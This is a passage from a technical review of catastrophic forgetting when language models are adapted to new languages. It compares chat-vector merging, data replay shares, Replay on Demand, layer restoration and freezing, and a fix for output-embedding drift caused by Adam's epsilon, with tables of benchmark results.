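The strongest evidence against the method comes from the study in which Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted chat models to seven languages. They added about 10,000 new tokens for each language and trained on at most 250,000 web documents. They compared two ways of getting an assistant. One was the chat vector. The other, which they call ElChat, trains the assistant directly and then applies both of the repairs already described, averaging its weights with the original assistant's and copying back the special tokens' vectors. It needs no base model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over languages:

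| Method | Instruction following (IFEval) | English arithmetic (GSM8K) | Bengali and Telugu arithmetic (MGSM) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat vector | 38 | 33 | 27 | 3.04 |
| Averaging only | 39 | 37 | 32 | 2.65 |
| ElChat | 47 | 58 | 46 | 2.92 |

Adding the chat vector gave the best conversation score and the worst arithmetic score. It beat the adapted base model in only five of ten comparisons on general English tasks, so it often failed to restore even what the base model had lost. For Llama, it also scored below the original assistant on multiple-choice tests in the target languages, and 11 points below it on truthfulness.

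The chat vector did better on some tests with Qwen2.5 7B. It scored 60 on Bengali arithmetic, against 46 for ElChat and 23 for the original assistant. It also often beat ElChat on two safety tests, by up to 6 points. Overall in the target languages, the chat vector and ElChat each won about half the time.

ElChat also declined, ending about 16 points below the original assistant on IFEval. In their later paper on freezing weights, Yamaguchi and colleagues write that repairs of this kind "largely fail to mitigate catastrophic forgetting". They did not test either repair again in that paper, so the statement rests on the earlier results. They suggest that merging might still be worth combining with their own method.

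### Weighing the two sets of results

The papers disagree partly because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues mostly compared the merged model with other Chinese models, and it scored better. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured how much of the original assistant's English performance remained. Huang's one comparison of that kind also shows a loss, of 0.87 points out of 10, and GPT-4's overall grade for an answer probably doesn't reflect many of the failures that IFEval and arithmetic problems reveal.

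| Study | New text | What the merged model did |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese, 3.1 billion tokens for the 13B model | Better than instruction tuning in Chinese; small loss in English (7B) |
| rinna | Japanese and English, 18 billion tokens | Better than QwQ in Japanese, after extra training |
| ABEJA | Japanese and English, 100 billion tokens | Strong in Japanese; some Chinese in its answers |
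| Guerra and colleagues | 17,000 Portuguese reports | Better than the assistant only below full strength |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Seven languages, up to 250,000 documents each | Mixed in the target language; large losses in English |

The amount of text does not explain the pattern, because the Japanese models were trained on the most, 18 and 100 billion tokens, and did well. Distance in weight space probably explains it better. Both Japanese companies mixed in English, and in the Basque experiments of Elhady and colleagues, mixing in English kept Llama 2's weights much closer to their starting values. The source models had also seen far more Japanese than Amharic or Burmese, so they had less to change.

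Other differences between the studies could also explain their results, but no study has tested them separately. The Japanese reasoning models were trained further after the merge, which could have repaired some of its faults. Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the vocabulary and trained only a few layers, whereas Huang and colleagues' vector was meant for a model whose weights had all shifted a little. Changes to the vocabulary may matter a lot, since the special tokens' vectors accounted for 8 points on IFEval and 21 on arithmetic in ElChat. However, the Breeze merge worked well even though it left out the embeddings.

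In comparisons on the same raw text, learning the change on the base model has usually beaten learning it on the assistant, as it did for Chinese and for the drilling reports. Even in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, the chat vector scored 38 on IFEval, slightly above the roughly 34 of an assistant trained directly on raw text with no repair. The chat vector is therefore a sensible first attempt for a developer who has a public base model and a language the model already partly knows. It needs no training, so trying ten strengths takes only the time to test ten models, as long as the strength is chosen on different questions from those used to report the result.

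## How much of the original data must be mixed in?

The best share of replay varies between models. In tests on base models, even 1 percent of old text prevented about half of the forgetting, and 10 to 30 percent usually prevented most of it with little harm to learning the new language. Larger shares add little protection and leave less room for text in the target language. None of these tests included an instruction-tuned assistant, and ordinary text probably can't preserve an assistant's behaviour at any share.

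### What replay costs

A developer who can afford to train on 100 billion tokens and gives 20 percent of them to replay has 80 billion left for the target language. Keeping all 100 billion target-language tokens means training for longer. If $r$ is the share of replay and $D$ the number of target-language tokens, the total is

$$T = \frac{D}{1-r}$$

For 20 percent replay that comes to 125 billion tokens, a quarter more computing.

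| Replay share | Target-language tokens in a budget of 100 billion | Budget needed for 100 billion target-language tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 billion | 101 billion |
| 10% | 90 billion | 111 billion |
| 20% | 80 billion | 125 billion |
| 30% | 70 billion | 143 billion |
| 50% | 50 billion | 200 billion |

What replay displaces depends on whether the training budget or the target-language text runs out first. Japanese web text is plentiful, so every replayed token takes the place of a new Japanese one. Basque text runs out after a few billion tokens, so replay mostly takes the place of repeat passes over the same pages.

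The original data is often not public, and Chen and colleagues add in their survey that storing data takes up space and can raise privacy problems. Similar public text must then be used instead. For example, Thede and colleagues replaced the original data for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with the corpus NVIDIA published for its Nemotron models. A substitute may lack some of what the model originally learned from, and this matters.

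### From English to German and Chinese

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, developed a recipe that other developers soon used. They trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and then on 200 billion tokens of mainly German web pages.

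Part of the recipe concerns the learning rate. Developers usually lower it during pretraining, so a finished model has ended on a small one, here a tenth of the peak. When Ibrahim and colleagues continued at that small rate, the model forgot the least English but also learned the least German. They therefore raised the rate back to its peak over the first 1 percent of steps and let it fall again along a cosine curve:

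$$\eta = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min}}{2}\,\big(1+\cos \pi p\big)$$

Here $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak rate, $\eta_{\min}$ is the final rate, and $p$ runs from 0 to 1 during training. With this fresh schedule, the model learned German better than with any constant rate tested. It also forgot a great deal of English, with its loss on held-out text from the Pile rising from 2.17 to 3.56.

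Replay reduced that damage. The total stayed at 200 billion tokens in every run, so more English meant less German.

| Replay | German tokens | German loss | English loss | Forgetting prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 billion | 1.11 | 3.56 | |
| 1% | 198 billion | 1.12 | 2.83 | 53% |
| 5% | 190 billion | 1.12 | 2.57 | 71% |
| 10% | 180 billion | 1.13 | 2.46 | 79% |
| 25% | 150 billion | 1.16 | 2.33 | 88% |
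| 50% | 100 billion | 1.22 | 2.24 | 95% |

The first 2 billion tokens of English prevented more than half of the forgetting. Raising the share of English from 25 to 50 percent meant training on 50 billion fewer tokens of German and prevented only another 7 percentage points of it. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 25 percent, at which the average of the English and German losses equalled that of a model trained from scratch on all 500 billion tokens of both languages. When they moved the model from the Pile to a newer English collection instead, 5 percent was enough.

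The evidence comes mostly from loss, because the model was so small that it scored near chance on all but one of the German tests. On English tests, its average score fell from 34.0 to 29.2 without replay and to 32.5 with 25 percent replay. Larger projects have used similar shares. Ibrahim and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which used 30 percent replay while training on 6 trillion tokens to improve a model's coding.

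Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Language Barriers*, covered far more model sizes. They trained English models of 40 sizes, from about 50 million to 5.5 billion weights, and continued training each one on Chinese. They also trained models of the same sizes on Chinese from scratch. The adapted models needed 25 to 50 percent fewer Chinese tokens to reach the same loss. With 5.5 billion weights, for example, the adapted model reached the same loss after 70 billion tokens as the model trained from scratch did after 110 billion. The percentage saved was largest early in training and in the bigger models. It doesn't count the compute used for English pretraining, so it is a true saving only for someone who already has an English model.

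Without replay, the English loss of the model with 1.4 billion weights rose from 2.40 to 3.68, and smaller models did worse. Zheng and colleagues then trained that model on data containing 1 to 80 percent English. Its Chinese loss depended almost entirely on how much Chinese it had trained on. On this evidence, the only drawback of replay is that it uses up training tokens. The English loss rose at first and then fell, and with about 30 percent English it stayed below its starting value. The paper recommends 5 to 30 percent English in one place and 10 to 30 percent in another.

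Ibrahim and colleagues never got the English loss back to its starting value, even with 50 percent replay, probably because their model had already seen so much English. It had trained on about 740 tokens per weight. Zheng and colleagues trained on only 20, so their models still had plenty of English to learn, and replay taught them more of it. Models that developers adapt today are closer to Ibrahim's. Nemotron 12B, for instance, learned from roughly 20 trillion tokens, more than 1,600 per weight. For such a model, replay can limit how much English it forgets but probably won't improve its English beyond the starting point.

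### Predicting the share from small runs

Testing several mixing ratios at full scale takes a lot of compute, so two teams fitted formulas to smaller runs. Both formulas give the share of new text in the mix, and the rest is replayed original data.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, looked for the largest safe share of new text. They counted a share as safe if the loss on general text ended no more than 0.05 above its starting value and had stopped rising. For a model of a given size, they found that this largest share $R$ follows

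$$R = a\,T^{s} + b$$

where $T$ is the number of training tokens and $a$, $s$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. They tested it on four models that they had pretrained on Chinese, English and code, then trained on 20 billion tokens of mixed general text and financial documents. The predicted share of new text was 29.8 percent for 460 million weights and 47.8 percent for 3.1 billion. That means 70 percent replay for the smallest model and 52 percent for the largest.

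The smallest model could take 36.7 percent new text when that text was academic papers, which made up about a tenth of the original training data. Gu and colleagues conclude that the closer the new text is to the old, the less replay a model needs. Longer training also raises the safe share of new text, because the loss on general text rises at first and then falls, and a longer run gives it time to fall.

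Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, predict the loss itself, for any mixture:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The formula predicts the loss on one kind of text, and $r$ is that text's share of the training data. The other symbols are fitted constants. Que and colleagues fit the formula once for general text and once for the new subject. The last term grows quickly as $r$ approaches zero, which matches Ibrahim's finding that the first percent of replay helps the most.

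To choose a share, a developer sets a limit on how much the loss on general text may rise, then picks the mixture within that limit that has the lowest predicted loss on the new subject. Que and colleagues did this for Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion weights, using 10 billion tokens of mixed chemistry and general text and a limit of 3 percent. Their formula gave a mixture of 92.4 percent chemistry and 7.6 percent general text. When they trained on this mixture, the loss on general text was 2.9445, compared with a predicted 2.9458.

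Gu and colleagues' law gives 59 percent replay for a model with 1.6 billion weights, while Que and colleagues' gives 8 percent for a model of nearly the same size. Part of the gap comes from the teams' different limits on the loss. Que and colleagues allow a 3 percent rise, which is 0.086 here and well above Gu and colleagues' limit of 0.05, and they don't require the loss to have stopped rising. The models, subjects and training lengths also differ. The formulas can therefore help developers interpolate between their own test runs, but the percentages don't transfer to other projects.

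Neither team tested a new language, which seems to need more replay than a new subject. In Ibrahim's German runs, a 3 percent limit on the rise in English loss would have allowed a loss of about 2.24, and only the run with 50 percent replay got that low.

Que and colleagues also tested the case where text on the new subject is scarce, fixing the amount of music data at 5 billion tokens and adding varying amounts of general text. The loss on music was lowest, at 0.731, with 27 percent general text, compared with 0.740 at 20 percent and 0.749 at 80 percent. The differences are small, but they suggest that a moderate share of replay may not hurt a model's learning of a language with little text, such as Basque.

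### Replay on Demand

A fixed share spends the same amount on old text whether or not the model is forgetting anything. Thede and colleagues' method, Replay on Demand, decides at every training step how much old text to include and which passages to use. It needs a copy of the model trained beforehand on German alone, with weights $\theta_A$. Writing $\theta_0$ for the original model, $\theta_t$ for the model at step $t$ and $\ell$ for the average loss per token on a passage $x$, the scores are

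$$\rho_{\text{German}}(x) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_A}(x), \qquad \rho_{\text{old}}(x) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_0}(x)$$

The score of a German passage estimates how much the model can still learn from it. A list of random serial numbers has a high loss, but the German-trained copy can't predict it either, so the list's score stays low. The score of an old passage measures how much worse the model has become at predicting it since adaptation began. Thede and colleagues call both scores reducible losses.

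At each step the program draws 2,048 passages of 4,096 tokens, about half of them German and half old. It scores them all, ranks them in a single list and trains on the top 1,024. An invented example with four passages and room for two shows what happens over time:

| Passage | Reference loss | Loss at the start | Score at the start | Loss later | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German news | 1.80 | 2.50 | 0.70 | 1.95 | 0.15 |
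| German law | 1.90 | 2.30 | 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.02 |
| Old web page | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| Old maths textbook | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

At the start, the model is identical to the original, so every old passage scores zero and both places go to German passages. Later, the model has learned most of the German law passage and has begun to forget the web page, so the web page takes the law passage's place. The maths textbook is still left out because the model predicts it almost as well as before.

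The real runs also started without replay, which grew to 19 to 32 percent of each batch towards the end. This seems to conflict with the finding of Elhady and colleagues that English in the first tenth of training is enough. But the score responds as soon as forgetting appears, and Qwen3.5 and Nemotron were probably much better at German to begin with than Llama 2 was at Basque, so their early steps may have done less harm.

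The table shows the results after training on about 12.5 billion tokens of German and old text. Lower is better in every column. The rise in loss is measured on held-out old text, and the accuracy drop is an average over four groups of tests.

| Training | Nemotron 12B: German loss | Rise in loss on old text | Accuracy drop (points) | Qwen3.5-9B: German loss | Rise in loss on old text | Accuracy drop (points) |
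|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 1.793 | 0.407 | 9.6 | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| 17% replay | 1.810 | 0.122 | 6.7 | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| 32% replay | 1.813 | 0.077 | 4.9 | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| 65% replay | 1.872 | 0.051 | 2.9 | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| Replay on Demand | 1.788 | 0.073 | 5.0 | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |

On Nemotron, the method used 24 percent replay on average, a proportion that was not set in advance. The model learned German better than with any fixed mixture and forgot roughly as little as with the 32 percent mixture. The method replayed the kinds of text that the model forgot most easily at up to 2.1 times their share of the old data, and maths textbooks at less than their share.

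To test which part of the method matters, Thede and colleagues held the replay share fixed. Choosing old passages by score was then no better than choosing them at random, but choosing German passages by score lowered the loss on German. Choosing both by score from a single pool lowered it further and also substantially reduced forgetting.

The Qwen results are weaker. Replay on Demand used 16 percent replay on Qwen3.5-9B and slightly beat the fixed 17 percent mixture on both losses, 1.790 against 1.796 for German and 0.028 against 0.035 for forgetting. Compared with no replay, it also reduced the accuracy drop by 43 percent on this model and by 46 percent on the 4-billion-weight model. But accuracy dropped less with the fixed 17 percent mixture, by 5.2 points against 6.1 on the larger model and 9.0 against 10.7 on the smaller.

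Thede and colleagues attribute this to the stand-in data. NVIDIA's corpus is Nemotron's own training text, so a rise in loss on it is a direct sign of forgetting. Qwen was trained on other text, so its loss on NVIDIA's corpus could fall just because it adapted to that corpus, which would hide damage elsewhere. The gap was largest in reasoning and mathematics. This explanation is plausible, though a one-point difference between single runs could be noise.

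### The compute bill

Replay on Demand needs more computing per training token than a fixed mixture. Each step scores two passages for every one it trains on. By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass that calculates the gradients takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass that calculates the loss. If a forward pass takes one unit, training on one passage takes three and scoring two candidates takes another two, so each step takes about two thirds more computing. The German-only copy also needs its own full training run beforehand, which brings the total to roughly 2.7 times the computing of one run with a fixed mixture.

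A developer could instead spend the extra computing on more tokens. When Thede and colleagues trained Nemotron on the 65 percent mixture for twice as long, its German loss was 1.808 and its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. That run did slightly worse in German than Replay on Demand but kept slightly more of the old abilities, and by this estimate it used less computing. Replay on Demand is more attractive when the alternative is a search over several fixed shares, since each share tried requires another full run.

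Smaller models can do much of the extra computation. Thede and colleagues recorded the passages that the method chose for Qwen3.5-4B and trained the 35-billion-weight model on the same sequence, without using the larger model to score passages. The German loss was 1.751 and the accuracy drop was 5.0 points, compared with 1.753 and 4.4 points for a fixed 32 percent. Using the 4-billion-weight model only as the German reference for the 9-billion-weight model also worked, with an accuracy drop of 4.7 points.

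These results don't give a strong reason to avoid fixed mixtures. In the five German comparisons, 32 percent replay cut the accuracy drop by about half or more and raised German loss by at most 0.03. A developer who can do only one training run could reasonably start with 32 percent, or somewhat less if good substitutes for the original data are hard to find and target-language text is plentiful.

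### What no share can fix

Replay protects only what the old text contains. If the replay pool has no Polish, the model can forget Polish without any of the scores changing.

The same goes for assistant behaviour. The teams that measured these replay shares all adapted base models and replayed mostly documents. A model's loss on documents doesn't depend on whether it answers a user's question or ends its reply properly. An assistant could therefore lose both habits while its loss on old text stayed flat. Replay on Demand would then detect no forgetting and add no replay.

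Mixing in more ordinary English might not help. Developers use text like English news as a stand-in for the original data, but when Jindal and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on English news, the model lost about half of its gain from instruction tuning.

Conversations can serve as replay, as English instructions did for Sainz and colleagues' Basque assistants. Replay on Demand could in principle select from them too, though Thede and colleagues did not try this. The pool would need conversations in the chat template, with the original assistant as the reference. If the adapted model became less likely to produce the end-of-answer token, its loss on those conversations would rise, and the method would start selecting them for the training batch.

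## Where in the network does forgetting happen?

Forgetting happens in more than one part of the network, and which part matters depends on the new text and on the test. In 2026 two teams looked for it by restoring some weights to their old values or by freezing them during training. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, traced much of the loss in reading comprehension to a model's middle layers. Han and colleagues traced 31 to 51 percent of the loss on old kinds of text to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new text. These experiments are better evidence than a record of which weights changed most, because a weight can change a lot without doing harm.

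### Restoring a few layers

Ahuja and Blevins trained Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, jointly on web text in 32 languages from five families, with a budget of 5 billion tokens per family. Afterward, the model predicted text better in all 32 languages. Its translation score rose from 33.3 to 53.7 on chrF, which measures how many character sequences a translation shares with a reference.

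In contrast, average accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test that exists in many languages, fell from 69.9 to 60.2 percent. English was one of the 32 languages, and although the model's perplexity on English improved slightly, its English reading score fell from 81.3 to 67.4.

To find the layers responsible, Ahuja and Blevins averaged old and new weights, as Thede and colleagues did for a whole model, but only in a group $G$ of six neighbouring layers:

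$$\theta_l(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_l^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\theta_l^{\text{new}} \quad \text{for } l \in G$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the model is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 0$ the six layers return to their old weights. If restoring them raises a score, training harmed that ability by changing those layers, and if it lowers the score, the changes helped. The table shows the effect of full restoration ($\alpha = 0$) in points, averaged over the five families. Layers are numbered from 0.

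| Layers restored | Reading comprehension | Translation into English | Translation from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | +2.1 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| 5 to 10 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| 10 to 15 | +5.9 | −6.4 | −0.5 |
| 24 to 29 | −0.4 | −4.5 | −4.0 |
| 27 to 32 | +0.4 | −23.5 | −13.5 |
| 28 to 33 | +0.7 | −7.5 | −8.5 |

Restoring layers 10 to 15 recovered 5.9 of the 9.7 comprehension points lost in joint training, but lowered translation scores by 3.5 points, averaged over both directions. Restoring layers 27 to 32 barely improved comprehension and lowered translation scores by 18.5 points. Restoring layers 5 to 10 was the best compromise, though translation from Indic languages into English fell by 5.2 points, which the average doesn't show.

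The changes in layers 10 to 15 therefore harmed reading but helped translation. The translation result contrasts with Gao and colleagues' work on Qwen3, where training the middle layers did the most damage.

The translation results need some caution, because the original Gemma scored only 28.2 from Spanish into English but 41.3 from English into Spanish. Its Spanish is surely good enough for a higher score into English, so it may often have failed to answer in the format the prompt asked for. Part of the 20-point gain from joint training, and part of what the late layers learned, could therefore be the answer format.

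### Freezing, penalising change and restoring afterwards

Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model for each language family and tried three ways of protecting six layers, using layers 10 to 15 for reading and 5 to 10 for translation. They froze the layers during training, added a penalty that grew as the layers' weights moved away from their old values, or trained normally and restored the old weights at the end.

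| Model | Reading comprehension | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 4B | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| Joint training on all families | 60.2 | 53.7 |
| Joint training, layers restored | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| One model per family | 69.6 | 44.1 |
| Family models, layers restored | 71.2 | 45.2 |
| Family models, layers frozen | 71.1 | 43.1 |
| Family models, change penalised | 71.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of the family models' weights | 71.1 | 47.3 |

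All three methods scored slightly above the original model on reading comprehension, and they differed from each other by at most 0.2 points. On translation, freezing and the penalty did slightly worse than plain family training, while restoring the layers afterwards did slightly better. In rows with protected layers, the two columns describe different models, so the table doesn't show that any one protected model did well on both tasks.

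Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, had already found that training layers and then restoring their original weights can work better than freezing them from the start. They fine-tuned four assistants on English mathematics problems, and restoring a set of layers afterwards scored between 0 and 0.7 points higher than freezing the same set. They think that freezing some layers leads the others to learn less useful changes. Ahuja and Blevins' results fit this for translation, where restoring beat freezing by 2.1 points, but not for reading, where the two scored the same.

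Models trained on a single language family kept much more of their reading comprehension than the jointly trained model, but they translated worse in all five families. It is unclear why. The joint model used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and up to three times as many steps, so its weights probably moved further. Smaller weight changes may have preserved comprehension in the family-specific models, regardless of how the languages were grouped.

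Performance also fell in related languages that were not in the training text. In 22 of these languages, including Polish, Urdu and Icelandic, joint training lowered reading comprehension scores from 65.2 to 53.0, while the family models scored 62.6. Protecting layers raised the family models' score by about one point, still below the original model's.

Where forgetting happens in one model is a poor guide to where it happens in another, as the Austronesian family model shows. It left 57.5 percent of its translations empty and scored 25.0, below the original model's 33.8. In a second run of the same model, restoring layers 27 to 32 cut empty answers from 38.9 to 7.0 percent and raised the score from 29.7 to 40.3, whereas restoring the same layers in the joint model lowered its score by 18.5 points. The repair also worsened the Austronesian model's perplexity on the Austronesian languages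 from 6.75 to 7.95.

Ahuja and Blevins used one size of one model and one source of web text. They recommend running the mixing experiment before choosing which layers to protect, and don't present layers 10 to 15 as a general rule. The protected parameters need not be whole layers. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues freeze selected columns of weight matrices.

### Freezing one group of weights at a time

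Han and colleagues studied smaller models and a sharper change in training text. They trained each model on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay and measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on held-out English and code. Most of the models were from Pythia, a family of research models with public training data, and the others were Qwen2.5 0.5B, TinyLlama 1.1B and OLMo 2 1B.

They divided the weights into three parts: the input embeddings, the output embeddings (which score each token as a possible next one) and the rest, called the body. They then subdivided each part by the typical size of its gradients during training and repeated the training with one group frozen at a time. The table gives, in percent, the share of forgetting that each freeze prevented and, in brackets, the change in how much Korean the model learned.

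| Model | Output embeddings, smallest gradients | Body, smallest gradients | Body, larger gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4 (+5.2) | 2.7 (+8.6) | 56.3 (−40.7) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7 (+2.0) | −1.3 (+0.3) | 43.8 (−23.8) |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0 (+0.1) | 0.2 (−0.5) | 57.0 (−13.5) |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3 (+1.6) | 0.7 (−0.3) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.0 (+4.4) | 0.2 (0.0) | 26.8 (−36.3) |

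Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients prevented a third to a half of the forgetting without hurting the model's Korean. Freezing the matching input embeddings had no effect. Few weights in the body have gradients that small, so Han and colleagues also froze the body weights with the smallest gradients, matching the number of output weights they had frozen. That prevented between 0.4 and 12.3 percent of the forgetting.

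They conclude that forgetting concentrates in the output embeddings, which overstates the result. In three of the five models, freezing the body weights with larger gradients prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did (last column of the table). It usually also made the model learn much less Korean, so those weights account for both the new learning and much of the forgetting. The output embeddings are better described as the place where a developer can prevent forgetting without reducing Korean learning. The shares overlap and don't add up to 100 percent, because freezing one part changes how the others train.

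### Why the output embeddings of absent tokens drift

The cause lies in the formula for the loss. The logit of token $t$ is $z_t = h^\top w_t$, where $h$ is the model's internal vector and $w_t$ is the token's output embedding. The probabilities come from the softmax, $p_t = e^{z_t}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, so when the correct next token is $y$ the loss is

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating gives the gradient for the embedding of any token $t$:

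$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \begin{cases} (p_t - 1)\,h & \text{if } t = y \\ p_t\,h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the English word "kettle" never occurs in the Korean text and the model gives it a probability of one in ten million at every position, the gradient for its embedding is always $10^{-7}\,h$. Each training step then moves the embedding away from $h$ and lowers the word's logit. A token that does occur gets a much larger push the other way each time it is the correct answer, but "kettle" never does. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) analyzes the same one-sided push for rare words.

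With plain gradient descent a push of this size would hardly matter, and it would fade as the probability fell. Adam removes that protection by dividing each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is a running estimate of its size, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient $g$ stays the same from step to step, then $\hat m \approx g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} \approx |g|$, and the length of the step is

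$$\eta \cdot \frac{|g|}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

The fraction is the share of a full step that the weight takes. At a gradient scale of $10^{-7}$ and the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, it is $10^{-7}/(1.1 \times 10^{-7}) \approx 0.91$, so the weight for "kettle" moves nearly as fast as the weight for a token the model is learning. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, it takes about a thousandth of a step.

| Gradient scale | Share of a full step, $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | Share of a full step, $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ |
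|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.50 | 0.0001 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Small steps add up because every entry of the embedding moves at once. If each entry moves by $\eta$ against the sign of the matching entry of $h$, the logit falls by $\eta \sum_j |h_j|$. With a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 1,000 entries with an average absolute value of 0.5, the logit would fall by 0.05 per step, or 5 after 100 steps, which would divide the word's odds by about 150. In practice $h$ differs from one position to the next, so the updates partly cancel. Han and colleagues tracked the weights with the smallest gradients for 120 steps and found that the net distance was 67 to 90 percent of the total path, so most of the movement was in one direction.

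Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, proved a version of this for a simplified model with one adjustable number per token. A training rule that uses only the sign of the gradient lowers the logit of an absent token by exactly $\eta$ at every step, without end. Tokens that do occur, but rarely, also suffer. For a close relative of Adam, Kar showed that a token appearing at regular intervals settles at a fixed fraction of its true frequency:

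$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the optimizer averages gradient sizes, often about 1,000. A token that appears once per 1,000 steps ends at 77 percent of its true frequency, and one that appears once per 5,000 steps at 22 percent. When tokens arrived at random, the bias was larger still for the rarest. This may help to explain why 1 percent replay prevents only part of the forgetting. It brings the English words back, but many of them only rarely.

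### Slowing only the output embeddings

Han and colleagues address this by raising $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone. Gradients in the output embeddings are typically between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in size, and those in the body are a hundred or more times larger. Raising $\epsilon$ everywhere would also slow the body, which does most of the learning. The change requires no extra computation, old data or list of English words.

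| Model | Rise in loss on old text | With the higher $\epsilon$ | Forgetting removed | Change in Korean learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% | +10.9% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% | +5.4% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% | +0.4% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% | +2.2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% | +1.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% | +0.8% |
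| Pythia 12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% | +1.1% |

The method removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting with no loss of Korean. It was less reliable on Pythia 410M than the table suggests, with reductions ranging from 5 to 47 percent over six random seeds. It also doesn't compensate for a bad learning rate. The smallest model, Pythia 160M, collapsed at the rate that had seemed best for learning Korean, and the higher $\epsilon$ made its forgetting worse. At a lower rate, the method removed 73 percent of its forgetting.

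The factor of 0.001 is a rough estimate, and it overstates how much $\epsilon$ slows a real embedding. Kyo (2026), in *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε*, followed the output embedding of one rare token in small models trained from scratch. When $\epsilon$ was raised from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$, the embedding kept 5 to 11 times more of its movement than the formula predicts from the original run's gradients, because the gradients change once the weights move differently.

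Developers have to apply the method during training. When Han and colleagues took finished models and subtracted the shared drift from the embeddings of absent tokens, they recovered at most 4.6 percent of the forgetting. They believe that other changes in the same embeddings compensate for the drift as training goes on, so removing only the drift leaves those changes with nothing to offset. This may be why copying back only the special tokens' vectors had so little effect in the ElChat experiments. In Gemma's middle layers, however, restoring the weights after training worked as well as freezing them.

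Combining the higher $\epsilon$ with replay reduced forgetting more than either did alone. On Qwen, 1 percent replay alone removed 27.7 percent of the forgetting, the higher $\epsilon$ alone removed 69.5 percent, and both together removed 79.8 percent. On OLMo 2, the corresponding figures were 38.4, 42.9 and 74.4 percent.

LoRA gives another test of where forgetting happens. It usually leaves the output embeddings fixed, and Qwen's loss on old text then rose by only 0.121. When Han and colleagues let LoRA change the output embeddings too, the loss rose by 2.820, about 23 times as much. Raising $\epsilon$ for the output embeddings reduced the rise to 0.252. Much of LoRA's reputation for forgetting little may therefore come from leaving those embeddings fixed. Low rank also matters. At the same high learning rate, a TinyLlama trained without LoRA but with its output embeddings frozen forgot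 far more than the LoRA version did.

### A forecast from token counts

If absent tokens cause much of the damage, a developer can estimate the risk before training. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the share of positions in old text whose correct next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. Computing it takes only a tokenizer and the two sets of text. The table gives the deficiency under Pythia's tokenizer and the resulting rise in loss.

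| New text | Vocabulary deficiency | Rise in loss, Pythia 410M | Rise in loss, Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 |

The ranking was right for both models and for Qwen. The size of the gap is misleading, because the Korean runs used a higher learning rate than the others. At the same rate, code raised Pythia 410M's loss by 0.325, about half as much as Korean. The measure also can't compare different models. Across ten combinations of model and text, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the passing threshold of 0.7 that the team had set in advance.

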